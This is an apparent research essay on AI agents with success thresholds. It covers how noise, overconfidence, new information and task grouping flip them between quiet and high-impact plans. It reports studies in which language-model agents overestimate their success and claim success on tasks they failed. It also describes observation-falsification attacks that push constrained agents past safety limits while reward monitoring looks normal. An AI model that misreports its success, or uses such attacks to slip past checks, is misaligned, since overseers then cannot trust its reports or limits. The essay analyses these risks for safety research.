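The last two rows isolate the effect of noise, because the agent makes no decisions along the way and only estimation error can make it choose the wrong policy. With a constant learning rate, it still ended on the wrong policy in 6 of 20 runs. In one run, the policy of flying directly both ways, which truly succeeds 81% of the time, twice appeared best after a series of lucky trips.

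A rough calculation gives nearly the same result. With a learning rate of 0.01, the estimate for the best policy has a standard error of about 0.021, so it falls below 0.88 about 17% of the time. Two faster policies succeed with probability 0.85, and each appears to reach 0.88 about 12% of the time. The agent chooses the best policy only if that policy appears to qualify and neither of the faster ones does. The probability of this is about 0.83 × 0.88 × 0.88, or 0.64, which would be about 13 runs in 20. Ding and colleagues observed 14.

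A decaying learning rate makes the agent consistent, which is useful only if it is converging on the right policy. When Ding and colleagues added a third planet to the version with the redesigned reward, none of 20 runs with a constant rate found the best policy. In another variant, they swapped the times of the two legs, which made a different policy the best. The algorithm with statistics on all trips still chose the previously best policy in 15 of 20 runs with a constant rate and in all 20 with a decaying rate. Choosing among complete policies avoids these failures but quickly becomes impossible in larger problems, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

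Space Traders is a demanding test for a threshold because the best policy is only 0.02 above it and two tempting ones are only 0.03 below. A task with wider gaps would cause fewer errors. But the agent stores its estimates in a simple table, while larger systems approximate them with neural networks, and Ding and colleagues expect that approximation to add further error. A wrong choice in Space Traders also loses only a few units of time. The same errors would be far more serious if the policy most likely to succeed had a thousand times the impact of the best one.

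### When every estimate is too high

Q-learning also has a systematic tendency to overestimate. It judges an action partly by the highest estimated value among the actions that could follow, and the highest of several noisy estimates is more likely than the others to be too high. The agent with 100 inadequate plans makes the same mistake when it accepts the ones whose estimates are too high by chance.

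In *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Giuseppi and Pietrabissa (2020) use a form of TLO in a controller meant to satisfy constraints with a set probability. They point out that overestimation may not matter much when a designer only wants the best policy, but that it could invalidate their controller's probability guarantee. In their simulations they used a variant of Q-learning designed to reduce overestimation.

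Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much damage overestimation does under different ways of scoring the options. They took a game in which a submarine looks for treasure and reduced it to a choice among ten options, where more treasure always takes more time. They compared three scoring rules:

- Linear scoring adds up treasure and time with fixed weights.
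- Chebyshev scoring compares each option with an ideal point and judges it by its largest weighted shortfall.
- TLO sets a time limit and picks the option with the most treasure among those that meet it.

For each rule, they tested the agent on 1,000 choices with randomly drawn weights or time limits. They added an error of up to 5 to the true values before each choice and checked whether the agent still picked the right option.

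Adding the same amount to every value did not change the choices under linear scoring, since all the totals rise by the same amount. Under TLO, even the smallest errors produced a substantial number of wrong choices, and with larger errors almost every choice was wrong. Chebyshev scoring fell in between. The mistakes under TLO were also more serious, measured against the worst choice available.

In one example with a time limit of 13, an option that took 14 units of time ranked eighth. An error of 2.5 in its favour made its time appear to be 11.5, which met the limit. It then ranked first because it offered more treasure than the other options within the limit.

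The experiment's design allows a rough calculation of how the share of wrong choices grows with the estimation error. An error of δ makes each option appear to meet time limits up to δ stricter than it really can. When the limit falls within that margin, the agent wrongly picks the option. The fastest option is an exception, because the agent would pick it anyway under such a strict limit. The limits were spread evenly over a range of 20, so the nine slower options make the share of wrong choices about 9δ/20, as long as δ is smaller than the gaps between the options' times. An error of 0.2 would make about 9% of the choices wrong, and an error of 0.5 about 22%.

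When Vamplew and colleagues drew a separate error for each value, all three rules did worse. Linear scoring now made mistakes too, but it was still much more robust than TLO.

They tested only overestimates, which would lead an agent with a capped goal to accept inadequate plans. Underestimates would cause flips for the same reason. If the agent in the running example underestimates both plans by 0.011, it becomes aggressive. The difference between the two estimates is still 0.039, so an agent that weighed success against impact at a fixed rate would not change its choice.

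### How well language-model agents predict their own success

Errors of one or two percentage points matter in these examples. Recent studies have found that agents built on large language models typically make much larger errors when predicting their own success.

These agents are not known to choose their plans by a success threshold, or to minimise impact once they reach one. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) offered language models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models' decisions were roughly consistent with maximising expected utility, given their own estimates of success and some aversion to risk. A model that decides this way loses little from a small estimation error near its cut-off. The measurements therefore show how a threshold rule would behave if a designer added one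 to such a model, but they are not evidence that today's agents flip.

All the models Barkan and colleagues tested overestimated their chances of success. They remained overconfident even after a series of contracts chosen so that they would fail half the time, although some became much more selective about which contracts to accept.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three coding models to estimate the chance that an agent built on the same model would succeed at each of 100 difficult software tasks. After reviewing the finished work, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% on average, but the true success rate was 35%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 77% against 22%.

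Smaller gaps appear on some other tasks. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had models estimate their chances of success before starting command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, the strongest of the three models, was too optimistic by 13 to 15 percentage points on average, and the weakest by 38 to 41. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, asked each model to read the log of its own attempt and forecast its score on hidden tests. Every model's average forecast was too high, by 13 to 40 points.

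An agent that is 13 points too optimistic would judge that a plan with a true success probability of 0.82 meets a threshold of 0.95. The plan would fail 18% of the time instead of the permitted 5%. If the agent were 40 points too optimistic, the true probability would be 0.55. Overconfidence isn't uniform, and averages over many tasks are weak evidence about plans near 0.95, but an overconfident agent would mostly err by settling for quiet plans that don't work well enough.

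Suvarna and colleagues describe one task that happens to fall close to the threshold of 0.95. GLM-5.2 gave itself a 96% chance and succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts, or about 91%. A threshold rule would have accepted the estimate, perhaps wrongly, but the standard error is about 5 points, so the true rate could well be 96%. Checking an estimate this close to the threshold therefore takes many attempts. If a plan truly succeeds 96% of the time, a test of 32 attempts puts it below the threshold whenever two or more fail, which happens about 37% of the time. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) notes that precise estimates take several compute-intensive runs per problem, and instead predicts success from the model's internal activity before it starts to answer.

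Agents are also unreliable judges of whether they have succeeded. On 361 computer-use tasks, *CURA* (2026) found that the stronger of two agents was right in 80.7% of the cases where it claimed success, and the weaker one in 44.9%. The stronger agent never reported failure, although it failed 71 tasks, while the weaker one reported failure 142 times. If a claim of success were enough to put an agent above its threshold, the agent would often stop pursuing a goal it had not achieved.

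Overconfidence doesn't guarantee quiet behaviour, however. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of settling 87 open mathematical conjectures. Its average estimate was 62%, but it solved only 9 of them, about 10%. Its highest estimate was about 90%, so with a threshold of 0.95, even an agent this overconfident would have judged no available approach good enough and looked for the surest one regardless of impact.

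Estimates can also cross the threshold during a task. Before work began, Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues was 99%. A quarter of the way through it was 87%, and three quarters of the way through it was 67%. An agent that used these averages with the mode-switching rule would start out quiet and soon become aggressive. The change would tell it very little about its real prospects, because confidence fell by similar amounts in attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed. (The estimates came from separate copies of the model with different instructions, so part of the drop may come from how the researchers asked.)

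Confidence doesn't always fall during a task. Barkan and colleagues found that several Claude models became more overconfident as they worked through an easier set of software tasks. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), which covers long multi-step tasks, average confidence was 77% at the halfway point, though only 31% of attempts would go on to succeed, and it was still 65% at the end. Whether an agent's estimate drifts up or down seems to depend on the model, the task and how the agent is asked for the estimate.

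Correcting the average error is fairly easy, but it doesn't make a threshold of 0.95 work. Kaddour and colleagues showed that a simple statistical rescaling removed nearly all of GPT-5.2-Codex's overconfidence, but its estimates still separated successes from failures poorly. A randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With so little separation, calibrated estimates have to stay fairly close to the overall success rate, here 35%, so almost none would reach 0.95. An agent that had reached its threshold too easily before the correction would now be below it nearly all the time, and would choose the plan most likely to succeed, whatever that plan's impact.

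Training an agent on the outcomes of its own attempts can improve its estimates further. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small language-model agent according to how closely its stated confidence matched the result. In simulated household tasks, the average gap between confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. A gap of 0.12 is still more than twice the distance between a threshold of 0.95 and certainty.

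The training reward can create problems of its own. In one version, Hathidara added a small bonus for avoiding extreme confidence. If an agent states confidence c and its true chance is p, its expected reward is highest when

c = (p + 0.2) / 1.4

An agent that learned this perfectly would report about 0.86 even when it was certain to succeed. Its reports could never reach a threshold of 0.95, so under either rule it would keep maximising its chance of success indefinitely.

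## How new information reverses the agent's plans

Accurate estimates would prevent the flips described so far, but they would not make the agent's choices stable. An agent that knows every probability exactly can still prefer one plan before it learns something and the other afterwards. This happens because a threshold makes the agent's preferences violate independence, the axiom that mixing the same third lottery into two options in the same proportion does not change which one is preferred.

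Suppose an agent with a threshold of 0.95 has two plans. The quiet plan succeeds with probability 0.95 and has no impact. The high-impact plan is certain to succeed and has an impact of 10. Both reach the threshold, so the agent prefers the quiet one. Now suppose each plan depends on a fair coin toss. On heads the agent carries out the plan, and on tails the plan fails and has no impact.

| | Quiet plan | High-impact plan | Choice |
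|---|---|---|---|
| Without the coin | success 0.95, impact 0 | success 1, impact 10 | quiet |
| Behind the coin | success 0.475, impact 0 | success 0.5, average impact 5 | high-impact |

When both plans depend on a coin flip, neither plan's chance of success reaches the threshold, so the agent picks the likelier one, which has a chance of 0.5 rather than 0.475. If the coin then lands heads, the agent is back in the situation in the first row and prefers the quiet plan again.

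A small shared risk can have the same effect as the coin. Suppose that in the running example there is a 2% chance of a power cut that would ruin either plan. The quiet plan's chance of success falls from 0.96 to 0.941 and the aggressive plan's from 0.999 to 0.979, so only the aggressive plan still meets the threshold. Any shared risk above about 1% is enough to cause this switch. The agent accepts a thousand times the impact because of a risk that neither plan can reduce. If it then learns that the power supply is safe, it returns to the quiet plan.

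Sometimes the agent would change its mind whatever it learned. Suppose the high-impact plan has to start before the toss, so that its impact of 10 occurs on tails as well. Before the toss, the agent chooses the high-impact plan. After heads, it would prefer to have chosen the quiet plan. After tails, both plans fail, and an agent that follows TLO would again prefer the quiet plan because it has less impact.

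Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, found the same pattern in a rule for moral choice that he calls filtered maximization. The agent discards every act that carries too much risk of violating a duty, then chooses the best of the rest. In his example, the agent is pointing a gun at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the first chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger kills her, but not pulling it leads to many other deaths. If any other chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger only frightens her. A 1% risk of killing is small enough to pass the filter, so with enough other lives at stake the agent should pull the trigger. But if it knew which chamber was loaded, it should not pull the trigger, whichever chamber that was, because a certain killing is forbidden and frightening Amber would achieve nothing. Barrington thinks there are reasonably strong arguments on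 both sides about whether this is a defect.

Barrington is less troubled by the failure of independence. Suppose two acts share a 2% chance of killing someone, and the second act adds another 4% but avoids some other harm. A limit of 5% rules out the second act, because its total risk is about 6%. If the shared danger passes, the second act's risk falls to about 4% and the agent may choose it. Barrington replies that when a limit applies to the total risk, the agent obviously can't ignore part of that total. This explains why the ranking changes, but not what an agent will do when it can foresee the change.

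### Trades before and after the toss

An outsider can exploit the reversal by trading with the agent. The agent doesn't care about money, so the exploitation makes it cause extra impact instead of losing money, for example by doing the outsider a favour that has its own side effects.

Suppose the agent starts with the quiet plan behind the coin. Before the toss, a trader offers to exchange it for the high-impact plan, and the trade itself adds 1 unit of impact. The agent accepts, since 0.5 is more than 0.475. If the coin lands heads, the trader offers to exchange the plans back, which adds another unit. Both plans now reach the threshold, and the quiet plan has 10 fewer units of impact, so the agent accepts again and ends up with its original plan and 2 extra units. If the coin lands tails, the agent fails, as it would have anyway, and has 1 extra unit. In both cases, it would have done better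 to refuse every trade.

In that account, the agent judges each trade as though it were the only one. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes this from naive choice, in which the agent compares all the complete plans available and starts on the best one without considering whether it will follow through. Naive choice doesn't help here. The best complete plan is to accept the first trade and refuse the second, which gives a success probability of 0.5. The agent starts on that plan, but after heads its rule favours the quiet plan, so the agent pays to go back.

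An agent with foresight knows that it would go back. Accepting the first trade would leave it with the same success probability of 0.475 and some extra impact, so it refuses.

Gustafsson therefore uses a different set of trades that exploits an agent with foresight. The agent starts with the high-impact plan, which it will carry out if the coin lands heads. After heads, it will be able to switch to the quiet plan without adding any impact. Before the toss, a trader offers to lock in the high-impact plan in exchange for 1 extra unit of impact. Reasoning backwards, the agent sees that if it refuses, it will switch after heads, so its chance of success is 0.475, whereas accepting raises it to 0.5. It accepts and ends up with the plan it already had, plus an extra unit of impact whichever way the coin lands. It could have had that plan without the extra impact by refusing the lock and then not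 switching.

Since both probabilities are below the threshold, the agent with foresight would accept any amount of impact to raise its chance of success from 0.475 to 0.5. The agent without foresight would also accept any amount of impact for the first trade, but it would accept less than 10 units to return to the quiet plan. The agent with foresight could also act without a trader, by disabling its own ability to switch or by accepting some impact to avoid learning how the coin landed.

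A third kind of agent makes a plan and keeps to it. It decides to carry out the high-impact plan if the coin lands heads, refuses the lock, and doesn't switch, so the trader gets nothing. In Space Traders, choosing a complete policy before departure resolved a similar conflict between the agent's first and later decisions. But after heads, this agent still carries out the high-impact plan, even though the quiet one now meets the threshold. In the power-cut example, it would cause 1,000 units of impact because of a danger it knows has passed.

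Philosophers call this resolute choice. Gustafsson examines six accounts of how it could work and rejects them all:

- An agent that follows its plan against its own present preference is irrational.
- If it changes its preferences to fit the plan, the original preferences still look irrational, since the agent had to abandon them to avoid a loss.
- If adopting a plan makes it impossible to deviate, the agent has an extra option that the original problem didn't include, and that option can have a price.
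- A second-order preference for steadfastness belongs among the agent's overall preferences, which already cover everything it cares about.
- An agent that simply cares about having kept to its plan is giving weight to a past decision whose reasons no longer apply.
- A rule to follow the plan unless the agent prefers not to is no help here, because after heads the agent does prefer not to.

These objections to resolute choice as a standard of rationality don't rule out building a machine that stores a plan and carries it out. But such a machine would keep acting on out-of-date estimates of risk.

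### What the trades prove

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) disputes the common claim in AI safety that theorems show any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse for it than another available one. Thornley argues that the theorems usually cited don't show this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, shows that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if it satisfies its four axioms, and doesn't mention losses. Money-pump arguments do connect the axioms to losses, but they rest on substantive assumptions that may be false.

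Gustafsson's argument for independence assumes, among other things, that the agent reasons backwards from its later choices, that it will pay at least a little for what it prefers, and that options it can no longer reach don't affect what it should do now. A resolute agent rejects the last assumption. There also has to be a trader who can offer the right trades in the right order.

EJT's way of resisting such arguments doesn't help an agent with a threshold, because it applies to agents with incomplete preferences. These agents have no preference between some options but are not indifferent between them. Such an agent can adopt the policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. EJT shows that, under certain assumptions, this policy protects the agent from every money pump for completeness without ever making it act against its preferences. He adds that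 Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms depend on completeness.

But the agent here can compare any two plans, because it assigns each a number for its chance of success and another for its impact. Besides, Gustafsson needs completeness only for stronger versions of independence. The weakest version forbids only one pattern: preferring A to B while preferring B mixed with C to A mixed with C. The agent in the coin example has these preferences, and the argument against this pattern doesn't depend on completeness. The agent could avoid the loss by keeping to the high-impact plan after heads, but it would then be acting against a definite preference for the quiet plan.

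EJT also separates the claim that rational agents must satisfy an axiom from the claim that advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. The trades don't establish the second claim, because a machine with a threshold can exist and may never meet a trader. The reversal itself is the more practical concern, since it requires only a shared risk and some news about that risk.

### Why the usual defence of lexicographic preferences fails here

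A plain lexicographic order violates continuity, but it has a good defence against the charge of incoherence, which is that it is a limit of ordinary utility functions. Let q be an option's probability of success and let I be its expected impact. For any positive number ε, an agent can maximise

q − εI

Both q and I are averages over the possible outcomes, so this function is an ordinary expected utility and satisfies all four axioms. Impact matters less as ε shrinks, and for any two options, a small enough ε makes the function rank them as the lexicographic order does.

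A plain lexicographic order also satisfies independence. If one option is more likely to succeed than another, mixing the same third option into both shrinks the difference but can't reverse it. If they tie on success, they still tie after mixing, and the same reasoning then applies to impact. Gustafsson mentions a lexical rule that satisfies every axiom except continuity, and reports that no money pump can lead it to a sure loss.

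In the coin example, an agent with a plain lexicographic order prefers the high-impact plan both without the coin, because 1 is greater than 0.95, and with it, because 0.5 is greater than 0.475. New information about the coin therefore doesn't reverse its choice. But the agent is consistent only because it always chooses the high-impact plan, which the threshold was meant to prevent.

With a threshold of 0.95, the corresponding function is

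min(q, 0.95) − εI

Without the coin, the quiet plan scores 0.95 and the high-impact plan scores 0.95 − 10ε, so the agent prefers the quiet plan for every positive ε. With the coin, the scores are 0.475 and 0.5 − 5ε, so the agent prefers the high-impact plan whenever ε is below 0.005. The reversal therefore occurs well before these functions reach the limit.

No other series of ordinary utility functions approaches the threshold order either. If one did, all its functions from some point on would rank the quiet plan above the high-impact plan, as the agent does. Each function satisfies independence, so each would still rank the quiet plan higher once the coin flip is added. But the agent then prefers the high-impact plan, so the functions can't be approaching its order.

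### Ten goals or one

A threshold also makes the agent's behaviour depend on how the designer divides up its work. Suppose the agent has ten independent goals and achieves each with probability 0.95. If each goal has its own threshold of 0.95, the agent meets all ten. If the designer instead gives it the single goal of achieving all ten, with the same threshold, the same behaviour falls short because its probability of success is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The agent would need a probability of about 0.995 for each goal to reach the threshold. If the goals weren't independent, the joint probability at 0.95 each could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.95.

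Testing the goals jointly instead of separately can greatly increase the agent's impact. Suppose the agent can choose between the quiet and aggressive plans of the running example for each of the ten goals. With separate tests, it uses ten quiet plans, for a total impact of 10. With one joint test, ten quiet plans succeed together only 66% of the time, and the least disruptive combination that passes is nine aggressive plans and one quiet one. This combination has a success probability of 0.999⁹ × 0.96, or about 0.951, and a total impact of 9,001.

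If the agent pursues the goals one after another, each success is new information that can change its plan for the rest. Assume it stops after a failure, since it can then no longer achieve all ten. At the start, it is best to use the quiet plan first, because there is then a 4% chance that the aggressive plans will never be needed. But after the first success, the agent can make a new joint plan for the remaining nine goals that again begins with a quiet plan. A naive agent puts off its aggressive plans after every success and never uses them.

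An agent with foresight knows that it will use the quiet plan for the last goal. Working backwards, it finds that it has to use the aggressive plan for each of the first nine goals.

| Agent | Plans it carries out | Chance of achieving all ten | Impact if all ten succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | ten quiet | 0.66 | 10 |
| With foresight | nine aggressive, then one quiet | 0.951 | 9,001 |
| Keeps to its original plan | one quiet, then nine aggressive | 0.951 | 9,001 |

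The naive agent does by far the least damage. But it fails about a third of the time, even though at every step it has a plan with at least a 0.95 chance of achieving the remaining goals.

### The same problem in ethics

Moral philosophers have a similar debate about absolutism, the view that some kinds of act are wrong whatever the consequences. An absolutist must decide how to treat acts that might be of a forbidden kind. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers three answers. The first forbids an act if there is any chance that it is of such a kind, which rules out almost everything. The second forbids an act only if this is certain, so the prohibition almost never applies. The third sets a threshold, and good consequences can justify an act only if the risk is below it.

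One objection to a threshold is that two acts can each be within the limit while the pair exceeds it. Smith and Jackson (2006) raised it in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, using the example of killing a skier who endangers several other people, perhaps unintentionally. Huemer bases his version on a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if A is acceptable whether or not you do B, and B is acceptable whether or not you do A, then doing both should be acceptable. Quiet plans for two independent goals violate this principle under a threshold of 0.95, since each plan succeeds with probability 0.96 but both succeed with probability only 0.92.

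One reply is to apply the limit to whole sequences of acts, so that the second act becomes wrong once the agent has done the first. Huemer tests this on criminal trials. If a court convicts only when the chance that the defendant is innocent is a thousandth of the permitted risk, it still reaches the limit after roughly a thousand convictions, and a large society holds far more trials than that. It is also unclear whose acts should count. If everyone's do, each new trial needs stronger evidence because of what other juries have done. If only a juror's own acts count, the same evidence could be enough for one juror and too little for another who has already convicted someone on a 96% probability of guilt.

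Another reply limits the risk to each individual instead of the total risk. Huemer considers the result absurd. With a limit of 10%, a soldier may not shoot one person who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. But he may let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people, because each inhabitant faces only a 10% risk.

Barrington considers a different kind of grouping, that of the ways a single act can go wrong. On some theories, agents should ignore any possibility whose probability is below a cut-off. In his example, two commanders want to test identical missiles, each with a 0.4% chance of going astray. If Boris's went astray, it would hit a building with 100 people in it. Doris's has a 0.2% chance of hitting a building with 99 people in it and a 0.2% chance of hitting one with 101. With a cut-off of 0.3%, Boris has to take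 the danger into account but Doris may ignore it. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Moral Priorities under Risk*, argues that theories with lexical priorities can still give satisfactory guidance in risky situations, but Barrington objects that this approach also depends on ignoring small probabilities.

His own filter avoids the problem by adding up all the ways an act could violate a duty, each weighted by its probability and seriousness. Boris and Doris then get the same answer, because each test causes 0.4 deaths on average. A success estimate also avoids the problem if it includes every way a plan could fail. An agent that ignored all failures with a probability below 1% could overlook ten separate failures of 0.9% each, which have a combined probability of almost 9%.

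But adding up the risks of each act doesn't settle how to group several acts. In one of Barrington's examples, the limit on expected violations is 1,000 units, so two acts of 600 units each would pass if judged separately but fail if judged together.

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney addresses a further complaint, that any particular threshold is arbitrary, by deriving one from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint her house, but you would rather go to a game. Suppose also that keeping a promise ranks above everything else, breaking one ranks below everything else, and the game is better than painting if you made no promise. Painting then dominates the game exactly when the probability that you promised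 is at least 0.5. Tarsney also uses dominance to answer the grouping objection, though he calls that answer "intuitively imperfect".

His derivation doesn't supply a threshold for an agent with a capped goal. The aggressive plan is more likely to succeed, but the quiet plan is more likely to succeed with little impact, so neither dominates at any threshold. The designer has to choose both the threshold and how to group the tasks. That may be acceptable when the tasks are clearly separate, such as unrelated orders from different customers. It is riskier if the agent sets its own subgoals, because it can make its requirement looser or stricter by dividing the same work differently.

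Huemer concludes that the most straightforward solution is to give up absolute priority. If a reason has finite weight W when it certainly applies, it has weight pW when it applies with probability p. An agent that gave each of ten goals its own finite weight, and weighed the total against impact, would make the same choices whether the designer listed the goals separately or together.

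## How outsiders can move the success estimate

Some people would gain if the agent's behaviour suddenly changed at the success threshold, and they can try to cause this by changing what the agent believes. Accidental noise also moves the success estimate, but not in a direction useful to anyone.

An outsider may want to push the estimate below the threshold so that a quiet agent starts pursuing its goal aggressively. A paperclip supplier would profit if an agent that needs ten paperclips bought a warehouse full of them to be sure it had enough, and a rival of the agent's owner might want the agent to do damage that the owner would be held responsible for. Another outsider may want to push the estimate up to the threshold while the goal is still unmet, so that the agent is falsely satisfied. For example, a contractor who delivered eight paperclips would want the agent to believe it has ten.

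The threshold makes such manipulation cheap. In the running example, lowering the estimate for the quiet plan from 0.96 to just under 0.95 is enough to raise the agent's impact a thousandfold. (With a smoothed threshold, a bigger change in conduct would generally need a bigger change in belief.)

Under the mode-switching rule, the manipulator only has to move one number. Under the plan-selection rule, having several quiet plans gives some protection, as it does against noise, because the manipulator has to discredit all of them or something they all depend on, such as the agent's sensors. But a manipulator can also benefit from discrediting only some of them. For example, the supplier could cast doubt on every quiet plan except the one that uses its own shop. Someone who assigns the agent's work can also change its behaviour by regrouping the tasks, without changing its estimate for any of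 them.

### False evidence

The closest experiments come from safe reinforcement learning, where an agent has to limit some quantity, such as the number of steps a robot spends over a speed limit. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when someone falsifies such an agent's observations by up to a small set amount, without changing the world or the agent's policy.

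Their problem translates into this one as follows.

| Safe reinforcement learning | Agent with a capped goal |
|---|---|
| Earn as much reward as possible | Have as little impact as possible |
| Keep expected cost at or below a limit κ | Keep the probability of failure at or below 0.05 |
| Tempting policy: earns more than the best permitted policy, but costs too much | Tempting plan: has less impact than the best qualifying plan, but fails too often |

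Every tempting policy breaks the limit, because otherwise it would be the best permitted policy. For an agent with a capped goal, doing nothing is nearly always a tempting policy.

Liu and colleagues prove that if a tempting policy exists, the best permitted policy has an expected cost of exactly κ. Suppose instead that its cost c were below κ, and let c′ be the cost of a tempting policy. An agent could then follow the tempting policy with probability

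α = (κ − c) / (c′ − c)

and the supposedly best policy the rest of the time. Its expected cost would be exactly κ and its reward would be higher, which is a contradiction. In the earlier mixture of the quiet plan and doing nothing, c is 0.04, c′ is 1 and α is about 1%.

The lemma assumes that the agent can choose a policy at random at the start and follow it to the end. It concerns the average over many episodes, so a single episode may cost more or less than κ. Liu and colleagues say that random choice is often unnecessary, because in most environments the available policies cover a continuous range of costs. That range guarantees that some policy lies exactly on the limit, but the best one may still lie inside it. For instance, the agent that orders its paperclips from a shop keeps its spare 0.04 only if it has to pick a single plan. If it can choose at random, it skips the order about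 4% of the time and ends up at 0.95.

Liu and colleagues tested false observations chosen to maximise either the agent's cost or its reward. Maximising reward works because a policy can earn more than the best permitted one only by breaking the limit. This attack is also hard to detect, because the agent appears to be doing well to anyone who monitors only the reward. For an agent with a capped goal, the counterpart is false evidence that leads it to do too little. The agent would then fail more often than the designer allowed, but it would also have less impact, which an overseer might welcome.

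Researchers attacked simulated robots trained on one of two tasks. Some had learned to run fast while staying under a speed limit and between two boundaries, and others had learned to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. Without an attack, the robots almost never broke these rules.

| Task | Reward and cost without an attack | Reward and cost under the reward-seeking attack | Cost under the cost-seeking attack |
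|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 561 and 0.2 | 625 and 184 | 184 |
| Drone, running | 346 and 0 | 359 and 79 | 79 |
| Ant, running | 703 and 1.3 | 714 and 121 | 66 |
| Car, circling | 447 and 1.3 | 296 and 89 | 39 |
| Drone, circling | 707 and 4.6 | 122 and 20 | 24 |
| Ant, circling | 187 and 4.5 | 232 and 81 | 67 |

The reward-seeking attack raised the reward in four of the six tasks, so monitoring the reward would not have revealed it. An older attack, which tries to change the agent's actions as much as possible, raised the cost much less. It mostly made the robots perform badly, which may have kept them away from danger. In the car's circling task, it did less harm than random noise.

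These experiments are evidence about false satisfaction more than about provocation, since the robots had no rule that made them aggressive when they seemed to be falling short. The lemma is relevant to both kinds of manipulation, because an agent exactly at the threshold has no margin against either.

Liu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the harm from a given amount of falsification. Let ε be the largest permitted falsification, and let L be the policy's sensitivity, meaning how quickly its action probabilities can change as the observation changes. If someone falsifies a single observation, the expected cost rises by at most

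2Lε ( pC + γC / (1 − γ) )

where C is the highest possible cost of one step, p is the highest chance of entering an unsafe state on the next step, and γ is the discount factor for later costs. Halving the policy's sensitivity halves the bound.

The bound for a whole episode also contains a term that grows with the square of Lε, and it quickly becomes too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99, C = 1 and Lε = 0.01, it allows an extra cost of more than 980, although the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100. At Lε = 0.001 it allows about 28. There may be no bound at all for an agent with a sharp threshold, because its behaviour changes completely when its estimate moves from 0.9501 to 0.9499. This happens however close together the observations that produce those two estimates are, so no finite L describes the agent at the threshold.

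As a defence, Liu and colleagues retrained the robots while falsifying their observations. The running car's cost under attack fell from 184 to almost zero, but the car lost about 10% of its normal reward. The drone lost 56% of its normal reward in the circling task. Protecting an agent with a capped goal in this way would presumably increase its impact.

Later tests of these defended policies were less encouraging. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that needs recordings of safe behaviour but no access to the agent's internals. In the drone's running task, the policies trained under attack had costs of 108 and 210, compared with 66 for the undefended policy. Training that penalises a policy for reacting strongly to small changes in its observations worked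 better. One version cut the cost in the car's circling task from 97 to 0.8, though this kind of training also reduced the running drone's normal reward from 1,137 to 553.

Liu and colleagues had ranked the two defences the other way round. The falsifications in the later comparison were two to four times as large as those in the original tests, which may explain part of the difference. Fan and colleagues also tested only one policy for each defence and task. They found that the running cars trained to drive more slowly had a cost of zero under moderate falsification. Under larger falsifications, these cars had costs of 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the ordinary car. The attack also worked outside simulation, where a small wheeled robot left its indoor track in 17 of 19 runs under attack and in none of 20 runs without it.

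Deceiving several agents at once can do disproportionate harm. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) studies teams of agents with safety limits, where the agents that still see correctly can partly make up for the others' mistakes. Its upper bound on the extra cost is proportional to the size of the falsification and to the square of the number of deceived agents, so deceiving twice as many agents quadruples the bound.

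Outsiders can also interfere with the environment itself. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) points out that the interference that most reduces an agent's reward may not be the interference that does most to make it break its limit. A defence against only one worst case can therefore miss the other. *TCRL* (2026) addresses falsifications linked from one step to the next, which earlier defences often neglect. Averaging many readings gives little protection against these, because the errors don't cancel out.

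### True evidence, selected by someone else

Even without lying, a manipulator can influence the agent by choosing what the agent learns. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out the limits of this influence in *Bayesian Persuasion*.

In their main example, a judge thinks a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and will convict if the probability is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of guilt. He chooses how to investigate but has to report the full result. The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of the time if the investigation reveals the whole truth.

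The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. It incriminates 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of defendants, half of whom are guilty, which is just enough for a conviction. The judge therefore convicts 60% of the time, although she knows only 30% of defendants are guilty and understands what the prosecutor is doing.

The judge's beliefs after the investigation, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her belief beforehand. Here, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only restriction, so the prosecutor can produce any set of beliefs with the right average. The prosecutor does best by bringing the judge exactly to her threshold as often as possible and leaving her certain of innocence the rest of the time. The prosecutor loses nothing in those other cases, because the judge would have acquitted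 anyway.

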